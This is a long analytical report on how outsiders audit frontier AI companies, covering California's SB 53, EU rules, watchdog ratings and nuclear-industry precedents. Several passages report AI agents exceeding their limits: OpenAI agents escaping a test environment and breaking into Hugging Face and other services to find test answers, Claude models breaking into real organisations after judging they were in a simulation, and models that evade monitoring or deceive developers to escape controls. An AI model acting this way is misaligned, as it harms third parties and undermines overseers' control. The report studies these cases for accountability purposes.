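*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. According to the paper, such testing produces evidence about the actual system, is easy to repeat, and works the same way on any model. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee is reasonable for a program that sorts job applications, but harder to accept for models that act on their own over many steps, because their behaviour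 can depend on what they take their situation to be. In one of Anthropic's tests this year, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet after reasoning that it was in a simulation.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. When developers did grant more access, they used one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could substantially influence the timing, the scope and what was published. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, not just its models, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest of their four assurance levels, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

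### Checking a claim about biology

Suppose a company states that its new model gives novices no dangerous help in biology. To check this, an outsider would need roughly the following evidence.

| Evidence | Is it public? |
|---|---|
| What the company means by "novice" and "dangerous help" | Partly, in the safety framework |
| The released model's answers to relevant questions | Yes, for anyone willing to risk their account |
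| The test tasks and the marking scheme | Usually only a description |
| A trial comparing novices who used the model with novices who used ordinary search | A summary, if the company ran one |
| Individual results and logs from that trial | No |
| Answers from a version without refusals | A summary at most |
| Proof that the company tested the same version it sells | No, only the company's word |
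| How much effort it takes to get past the filters | A summary at most |
| Records of customers who tried to misuse the model | Selected cases |
| What the training data contained on the subject | A general description at most |

The obvious first step is to ask the model. If it refuses, the outsider learns very little, because the model may lack the relevant knowledge, may have it but be trained to refuse, or may have it but sit behind a filter that blocks the answer. The company's statement might be true today in all three cases, but it would be much less reassuring in the last two if somebody stole the weights or found a jailbreak.

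The trial with novices is better evidence because it measures whether people get further with the model than without it. But its result depends on details that a summary can omit. If the participants had only an afternoon, or didn't know how to get the best out of the model, a finding of "no significant help" may reflect the trial's design. A small trial could also miss a real effect. A reader would need to know how many people took part, how long they had, the range of their scores, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

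An outsider might disprove the statement by getting a single dangerous answer from the model. The watchdog would need a biologist to recognise that the answer was dangerous, and could not responsibly publish the answer. The public would then have to decide whether to believe the developer or the watchdog, when each describes evidence it won't show.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 requires a report on each new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of any third parties, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. A company can put all this in its system card. An analysis by a California Assembly committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the law sets no particular standard for the disclosures. Companies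 must explain whether and how they assess and manage such risks.

SB 53 also lets companies black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The company makes the first decision about what to withhold, whereas in nuclear licensing it has to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before a document stays out of the public archive.

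Some of the most useful information goes to the state but not to the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online guide to the law. This reporting requirement is the only part of the law that regularly covers models the public cannot use.

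Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if people are in imminent danger. Californians cannot obtain these reports through public-records requests. Instead, the office will publish an anonymised, combined account each year, starting in 2027. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. An outsider may therefore learn how many incidents occurred but not whose models caused them.

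SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists stolen or altered weights that lead to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The statute also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A nuclear reactor operator, by contrast, must report a fault that *could* have disabled a safety system, even if nobody was hurt, and anyone can read the report. Outsiders learn much of what they know about the reliability of nuclear plants from such near misses, but SB 53 mostly leaves near misses out of its definition.

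The European Union collects more, but again mainly for officials. Under the code of practice, developers give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries of these only if and to the extent that they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if nobody was injured. The AI Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training content.

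New York and Illinois have also passed transparency and incident-reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Partnership on AI worries that both new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies disclose information privately.

### How outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents

Events this summer tested these arrangements. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a hacking test.

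OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent, a copy of the model working on its own, left the first message for other agents on an improvised message board on 12 May. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how much it mattered. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June and that staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems in the second week of July.

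The public first learned of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests four days later and announced its role on 21 July. Its investigation had started with its own alarm on 19 July, so OpenAI would probably have discovered the attack without Hugging Face's disclosure. But then it would have had much more control over when the public found out.

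More details came out unevenly. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University. She wanted far more information "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own announcement. One bullet point mentioned four accounts on four other services, but OpenAI (2026) did not name the services. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 July that an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud company, had confirmed that an agent compromised an account there.

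OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, which had investigated the models' behaviour, published their own findings the same day. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, highlighted the missed warning signs, which the public learned of three months after the first one. The disclosure was thorough by industry standards, but OpenAI decided what to include and when to publish it.

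No watchdog could have found the problem by testing OpenAI's products, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. For the same reason, Constantin notes, Europe's reporting rules may not have covered it. California's rules did not cover it either. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the local news site Mission Local, contrasts the law with an earlier, broader bill that the governor had vetoed. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

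Anthropic's incidents took longer to come to light because neither the company nor the two affected organisations it later managed to contact had noticed them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. A testing partner's computers had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic found the cases within two days of starting to look and published them on 30 July.

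The search had also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a batch of unchecked transcripts, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it on 9 September, about eight months after it happened. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders can't repeat that search, but the August discovery is a good argument for outside review even when the reviewer finds nothing, because preparing the records can turn up cases that the company's own review missed.

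In October Anthropic described a further set of cases, some on websites run by American government agencies. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but did not name them in public, partly at the request of the organisations involved and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Within weeks, reporters identified some of the places Claude had reached. Public Citizen and other groups are now suing the leading developers, and Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on press reports for its accounts of a false tip to the Philadelphia police, Claude's access to paywalled Georgia vote data, and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health database.

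There are signs that OpenAI is disclosing incidents faster. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reports that the company kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki forum. When its agents escaped from a test environment again in September, OpenAI disclosed it within about a week and paused training for a second time, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. By then reporters, legislators and other companies were paying close attention, and OpenAI may disclose incidents more slowly when that attention fades.

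### The legal risk of testing

Outsiders may have to break a released model's terms of service to test it properly. These terms commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards or seek dangerous information, and a safety tester may need to do both. The company's systems can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who types the same prompt, so the company may suspend the researcher's account, which can end a project halfway through. A group that has published criticism of the company may suspect that it was suspended for the criticism.

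Lawsuits are a more remote danger, but a small organisation must still consider them. American computer-crime law prohibits unauthorised access, and it is unclear how far this applies to someone with a valid account who tricks a model into misbehaving. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy was written with software flaws in mind and does not stop companies from suing. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The government refused in 2024 because it considered the real obstacle to be companies' control over their own platforms, rather than the copyright law.

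More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in March 2024 asking companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Brundage and colleagues support a version that protects only testers who follow established good practice, so that it does not excuse wrongdoing. Companies that sign the EU code already make a similar promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as leaving users' data alone. They also agree to give some evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards, though each company decides who qualifies.

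A safe harbour would place little burden on the companies and would remove a real deterrent to testing. But it would only protect testers when they use the access they already have, which for most watchdogs is black-box access.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some things from the public. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model indefinitely, out of the developer's reach, and use fine-tuning to remove its refusals. Publishing the questions and answers from a biological weapons test could help people trying to make such weapons. Training methods are valuable trade secrets that would interest competitors more than anyone else. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

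These reasons are much weaker when a reviewer has been vetted and has agreed to keep the material secret. A reviewer can run tests on the company's own computers without having a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of internal data could still allow someone to reconstruct parts of a model, and they suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. For more sensitive work, they propose secure rooms on the company's premises. Similarly, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person, and financial auditors read confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than outside reviewers, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

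The danger of misuse is a reason to choose reviewers carefully, for example by requiring background checks for anyone who reads biological test results. It doesn't justify keeping all outsiders from knowing how many people took part in a trial or whether the company stopped testing early. Trade secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold incident records, because a reviewer can learn when the alarm went off, who saw it and why the test continued without learning how to train a competing model. This year, OpenAI and Anthropic have each shared such evidence with outside investigators or agreed to, so they evidently consider it possible.

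Access is harder to arrange for a small watchdog. A group with five employees could not protect confidential logs from a government's hackers, so a company would be right to refuse to send them. The group could still read the logs at the company's offices, but the company currently decides whom to admit, and it has little reason to choose its fiercest critics. In a nuclear licensing case, by contrast, the licensing board can order the company to show a confidential document to an opponent's expert.

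## How do watchdogs grade AI companies from public evidence, and what are the grades worth?

Watchdogs without inside access to an AI company can grade it by listing what a careful developer should do, searching public documents for evidence of each item, and turning the results into a score. Some also send the company a questionnaire. The grades are most reliable on points that anyone can check, such as whether the company has published a promised report.

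### How the AI Safety Index is made

One of the broadest ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition came out in July and covers nine companies from North America, Europe and Asia. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (six indicators), such as tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers before release
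- current harms (nine), such as results on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (four), on how well a company's published rules identify, measure and control risks
- existential safety (four), such as plans for controlling AI systems that match or surpass people
- governance and accountability (four), such as legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
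- information sharing (ten), such as publishing the standing instructions given to a chatbot and reporting incidents to governments.

The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes mostly from the companies' own publications, with some press reports and outside test results. To fill gaps, the institute emailed each company a 35-question survey in April. Many of the questions are about whistleblowing, and others cover how the company uses its models in-house, who tests them before release, and whether those testers have financial ties to the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied, and the institute published their answers in full.

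Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Six are academics, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert graded only the domains in their own field, against a fixed standard rather than on a curve. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, so an expert who cares most about outside testing could base most of a company's risk assessment grade on it.

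The institute converts the grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. Each domain has the same weight, so the four indicators for existential safety count for as much as the ten for information sharing. The institute then converts the result back to a letter, rounding down, judging by the published scores.

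### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Grade | Score | Previous grade (Winter 2025) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
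| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in risk assessment. The experts complained that almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests. None had run a controlled trial to measure how much its current flagship model helps people do harm.

The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic used to promise to stop on its own if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but under its new policy it would only consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework now leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier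 versions of its framework. Outsiders can establish this kind of finding with confidence because the old and new documents are both public.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the Midas Project's research, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and defends the company. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not think Anthropic gave in to the pressure. But if a strict pledge led a company to interpret its own test results generously, a watchdog that saw only the pledge and the company's conclusion could not tell.

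### Three other scorecards

The Index depends heavily on expert judgement. Other raters have tried to leave less room for it by asking narrower questions.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. For instance, a company earns a point if it reveals how much energy it used to train its flagship model. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the research team compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every item separately and settled their differences by discussion. The team then sent each company its draft score and invited a reply.

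*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats and whether it pays people who report flaws. It uses only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

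The Midas Project also gave letter grades in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which checked whether companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in 2024.

| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | White House study | Seoul tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Question | How responsibly does the company behave? | How much does it disclose? | Has it shown that it kept its promises? | Has it published the promised rules? |
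| Scored by | Seven outside experts | The research team | The research team | The Midas Project |
| Best result | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 out of 100 | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, B- |
| Worst result | Mistral, F | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Apple, 13% | Six companies, F |

The rankings differ a good deal. OpenAI ranked first in the White House study but second to last among the six companies that the Transparency Index has scored every year. IBM has the highest Transparency Index score to date, yet it gave evidence of keeping only about half of its White House promises. These results are compatible because a company can publish its electricity use and say little about how it protects its model weights. But anyone who cites a rating as proof that a company is "responsible" needs to say what the raters assessed.

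### The complaint that OpenAI broke California's law

Since January, SB 53 has legally required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves, so watchdogs can also check a developer's conduct against its own framework. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating this requirement at least three times.

The complaint concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which the company designated as its framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines Tiers 1 to 3 for each category except manipulation, where it describes its approach as still exploratory. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow,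 heavily prompted tests. A Tier 2 model works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade many detection methods. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. As Forlini reports, none of the three system cards gave a tier for any category or had a section that matched one. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, rating Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level on that framework's scale. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers got no equivalent result for that risk, which had been in the news all summer.

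OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. OpenAI had said much the same when it published the framework in May.

The wording of the framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. The company promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but does not expressly promise to publish a tier number. It also says it will use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The complaint is therefore weakest on manipulation, for which no tiers exist, and fairly weak on cyberattacks, since a reader can compare the two scales and make a good guess at Astra's tier. It is much stronger on loss of control, because OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk, and it would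 be hard to argue that a system card with no section on the risk gives the details. SB 53's own requirement to publish assessment results also supports this part of the complaint.

The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. By early December, the state had given no public sign that it had acted on the complaint, though officials may investigate without saying so.

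The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the watchdog argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which in its view GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. According to Gallagher, two outside commentators found the wording perfectly clear, and OpenAI acknowledged having no robust way to test whether a model can work on its own for long periods. In a nuclear licensing case a board could have ruled on what the wording meant, but here each side only published its interpretation, and the model stayed on sale.

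### Breaches that outsiders would miss

The September complaint was about a missing publication, so the Midas Project needed only the framework and three system cards to make its case. A small group can do that work in a few days.

If OpenAI had instead added a section that put Astra in Tier 1 for loss of control, The Midas Project could not have checked it. The difference between Tiers 1 and 2 depends partly on whether the model can evade monitoring, and OpenAI holds the detailed results of those tests. An outsider would also be unlikely to discover if the company had cut a test short, reused results from an earlier version of the model, or released a model over the objections of its own safety advisers. OpenAI could probably have answered most of the complaint by publishing a few paragraphs and some tier numbers, without making the model any safer.

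Sometimes a company publishes enough for outsiders to check its conduct against its commitments. In August 2025 xAI issued a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could see the discrepancy because xAI had published both a numerical limit and a score. If it had set a vague limit, as most companies do, nobody could have shown that the model exceeded it. Critics who focus on broken precise promises may therefore encourage companies to make vaguer ones, unless they also mark companies down for vagueness, as the Future of Life Institute's experts do when they criticise frameworks without numerical thresholds.

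A Google case from February 2026 falls somewhere in between. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. It then upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further tests, which showed the upgrade was safe. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and the Midas Project suspects that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on that model from the start. The group could document the jump in the score and Google's changing answers, but it could not find out which model Deep Think had been using.

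SB 53 does little to fill these gaps. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the law is meant to let companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they say. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify those claims. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* is more hopeful about the law, but also says California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI companies.

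### Disclosure and conduct

The Transparency Index is designed to measure disclosure, so a company can earn full marks for reporting its carbon footprint even if the footprint is enormous. The other raters want to measure conduct but mostly have to infer it from what companies disclose.

Grading from public evidence can make a company look worse than it is. In the White House study, a company scored zero for a promise if it had not kept it or had kept it without publishing the evidence. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. Some of them may have excellent security they prefer not to describe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the promises did not oblige companies to publish anything. The Future of Life Institute says it has the same difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

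Companies can also get credit they haven't earned. In the White House study, 14 of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, regardless of contrary behaviour, because the promise was too vague to support a stricter test.

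The Future of Life Institute makes more effort to consider what companies do as well as what they publish. Its experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it. That enforcement was public. The experts could not have known about the Claude break-ins of January and April, which Anthropic itself had yet to notice, or about the OpenAI agent that had reached the internet eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade for risk assessment. The experts based that grade on the companies' descriptions of their testing, which were better than anyone else's, even though the testing itself was going wrong.

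Anthropic's documents show another way that a good policy can mislead readers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. A reader impressed by the detailed policy might wrongly assume that the law enforces it. A watchdog that checked only for legal compliance would probably pass Anthropic for following rules that require very little.

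### How far the graders agree

Wan and colleagues' two scorers for the Transparency Index agreed on 89.4 per cent of items before discussing them. In Wang and colleagues' White House study, the figure was 75.6 per cent. Such rates overstate the reliability of yes-or-no scoring, because two people who guessed would often agree by chance. If both scorers in the White House study had awarded points at random at the average rate, they would have agreed about half the time, so their actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. By the same calculation, the Transparency Index scorers got about three-quarters of the way. They had more precise questions, while Wang and colleagues had to decide what it means to "advance privacy" and attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises.

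The researchers can also overlook documents. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for the six companies that sent no report. The agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the humans found more than the agent on eight. The researchers used both sets of results, but few watchdogs have checked their own searches this way.

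The Future of Life Institute keeps its seven experts' individual grades confidential. It has a reason to, since an academic might hesitate to give a company a failing grade in public. But nobody outside the institute can calculate how far the experts agree, so a C could mean that everyone gave a C or that the panel split between B and D.

Small differences in the Index mean very little. If five experts grade a domain and one raises a company's grade by a single step, say from C to C+, the company's overall score rises by 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of a C+, and the report lists it as a C+ in one passage and a C in the table. But the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is far too large for one or two experts' tastes to explain.

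The experts' views on AI risk may affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel sceptical of that risk might have given the leading companies a B for existential safety, or left the domain out. It would have found it harder to rank Mistral, which had no published framework, above Anthropic.

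Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies for releasing their weights, which lets customers add their own safety controls. This objection is fair for some indicators. For example, one covers protections that stop customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company can hardly maintain these once anyone can download the model. But publishing weights doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework. Mistral was also among the bottom three in the Transparency Index, which awards a point for open weights.

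### Whether it pays to answer

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in the Index. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If an expert weighted the ten equally, a company that got full credit for answering instead of none would gain only about 0.07 points overall. But xAI, which had answered in earlier years and did not this time, missed a D- by 0.05 points.

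Answering the survey also gives the experts more information. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but the other companies could describe theirs in the survey. A frank answer can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a model broadly inside the company for a period before outsiders finished testing it. It was the only company to explain how outside testing related to internal use, and the institute then recommended that it assess the risks of internal use before such use begins.

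The effect of answering on a company's grade is hard to separate from the kind of company that answers, because a developer with a large safety team has more to report and more people to fill in the form. Z.ai answered and still fell from a D to a D-. The experts had plenty of other reasons to fail xAI, including reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

The Transparency Index offers better evidence because it reports scores from before and after the companies replied. The replies raised the average score by 9.71 points out of 100, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Some companies had corrected mistakes and others had disclosed new information, so the increase is not simply a reward for lobbying. But a company that ignores the researchers' emails probably scores lower than it could have.

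### What companies did after the criticism

The clearest evidence that ratings change behaviour also comes from the Transparency Index. In 2024 its researchers asked companies for reports instead of relying on public information. On average, each company released new information on 16.6 indicators, including the computing power behind some flagship models. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, and they credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, though both had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

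These gains were fragile. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, and the researchers did not score them. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The average score fell from 58 to about 41, partly because the researchers made the test harder. They replaced or tightened most of the questions and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

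The Seoul promise had mixed results too. The draft framework xAI published in February 2025 was largely placeholders, and the Midas Project listed xAI among the companies that had fallen short. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. By December, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such policies, while twenty had made the promise. The Midas Project's criticism may have sped some of them up, but so may approaching legal deadlines in California and Europe. Mistral had made the same promise in 2024, but the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from it in the summer of 2026.

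Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said that more than half of them now respond, whereas hardly any were interested at first. That is evidence that they care about the grade, though Tegmark is not a neutral judge of its influence. Meta published a more detailed framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, but it was also preparing for new legal requirements at the time. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause did so while the institute was regularly grading them on that kind of promise.

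Ratings may have more effect through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen read internal documents from the organisation behind the index and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups. She found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could adapt to their own purposes. No comparable study exists for the AI ratings.

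OpenAI's sharpest change of course this year was its request for a stronger SB 53, which Constantin reported. The request followed the Hugging Face attack rather than a bad grade. Legal deadlines also seem to influence companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that, within a year, it would add a director to its non-profit foundation who does not also sit on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, in which critics graded the company on the agreement's first anniversary, accepts that this met the requirement but notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

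## Where do outside watchers get technical expertise?

Judging whether a company's safety report is right takes technical knowledge. Nuclear watchdogs got much of theirs from engineers who had left the industry or its regulator. AI watchdogs can also recruit former insiders, but their knowledge goes out of date much faster than that of nuclear engineers, and confidentiality agreements cover a good deal of it.

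### Engineers who changed sides

On 2 February 1976 three managers in General Electric's nuclear division resigned together and told the press. Gregory Minor had been responsible for safety and control systems, Richard Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Dale Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed containment safety devices. They said they would work full time for a ballot measure to restrict new reactors in California. Voters rejected the measure that June by about two to one.

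Time magazine accepted that the three men were sincere experts but wondered about their timing. They offered no new arguments at their press conference, and General Electric said they had never told management of any broad concern. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" him to nuclear hazards. Minor said a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the year before had changed his mind. Their work after the referendum probably mattered more to outside scrutiny. They set up MHB Technical Associates, a consulting firm that advised state governments, federal agencies and foreign governments. Clients could hire people who had designed reactor systems without employing them year-round.

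Robert Pollard had left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) three weeks before them. He was an electrical engineer who coordinated the staff's licensing review of Indian Point 3, a reactor north of New York City. The agency's chairman, William Anders, learned of the resignation from Mike Wallace of CBS during a filmed interview. The journalist Grossman (2015) quotes Pollard's charge that the agency "suppresses the existence of unresolved safety questions". In a press release a week after the resignation, the NRC (1976) replied that during the licensing review, other staff had thoroughly examined and resolved every issue he had raised so far.

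Pollard and the General Electric engineers then testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Anders referred their concerns to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and a working group reviewed them at a public meeting, according to the NRC (1976) transcript. Pollard joined the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had helped lead the fight over emergency cooling, and stayed for 20 years.

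His successor, David Lochbaum, had worked in the industry for 17 years. In 1992 he and another consultant, Don Prevatte, were reviewing a plan to raise the power of the two reactors at Susquehanna, Pennsylvania. Lochbaum (2011) explains in *Susquehanna Spent Fuel Pool Concerns, and How I Ended Up at UCS* that the ventilation system for each reactor building could remove about 5.2 million British thermal units of heat an hour, which was what its designers expected from motors, hot pipes and light bulbs. They had not counted the pool of used fuel inside the building, which could give off up to 12.6 million units an hour.

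Normally a separate system carries the pool's heat out of the building, but the plant's safety analyses assumed this system would be off during a reactor accident. The pool would then heat up and boil. The steam would condense and drain into the basement, flooding emergency equipment there, while other equipment overheated. Radiation would keep workers from reaching the valves that refill the pool. An accident in the reactor could therefore lead to one in the fuel pool, which could disable the equipment for cooling the reactor.

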